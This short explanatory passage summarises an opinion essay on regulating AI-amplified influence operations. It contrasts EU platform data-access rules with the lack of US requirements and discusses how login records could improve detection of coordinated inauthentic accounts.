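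*The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, an opinion essay in The Regulatory Review, explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires designated large platforms to assess risks such as coordinated inauthentic behavior every year. They must also give vetted researchers access to data for independent audits. No US law requires this, though in October 2025 members of Congress asked platforms how common bots are and how the platforms work with federal agencies.

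Access to login and device records could fix a weakness in nearly all the detection studies, which test their methods on accounts that platforms have already chosen to expose. With these records, researchers could check whether one operator ran a suspicious cluster, even one the platform had never noticed, and count how many genuine users a detector flags. The records would also reveal a lot about innocent people, so a platform would have reason to release them only in a protected form, or to let researchers run tests without taking the data away.

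The essay acknowledges that the European rules don't fully close the gap, because they require only platforms to share data. Someone studying a campaign in Europe could ask for records of its accounts' activity, but would still rely on an AI provider to volunteer information about what the operators had planned.
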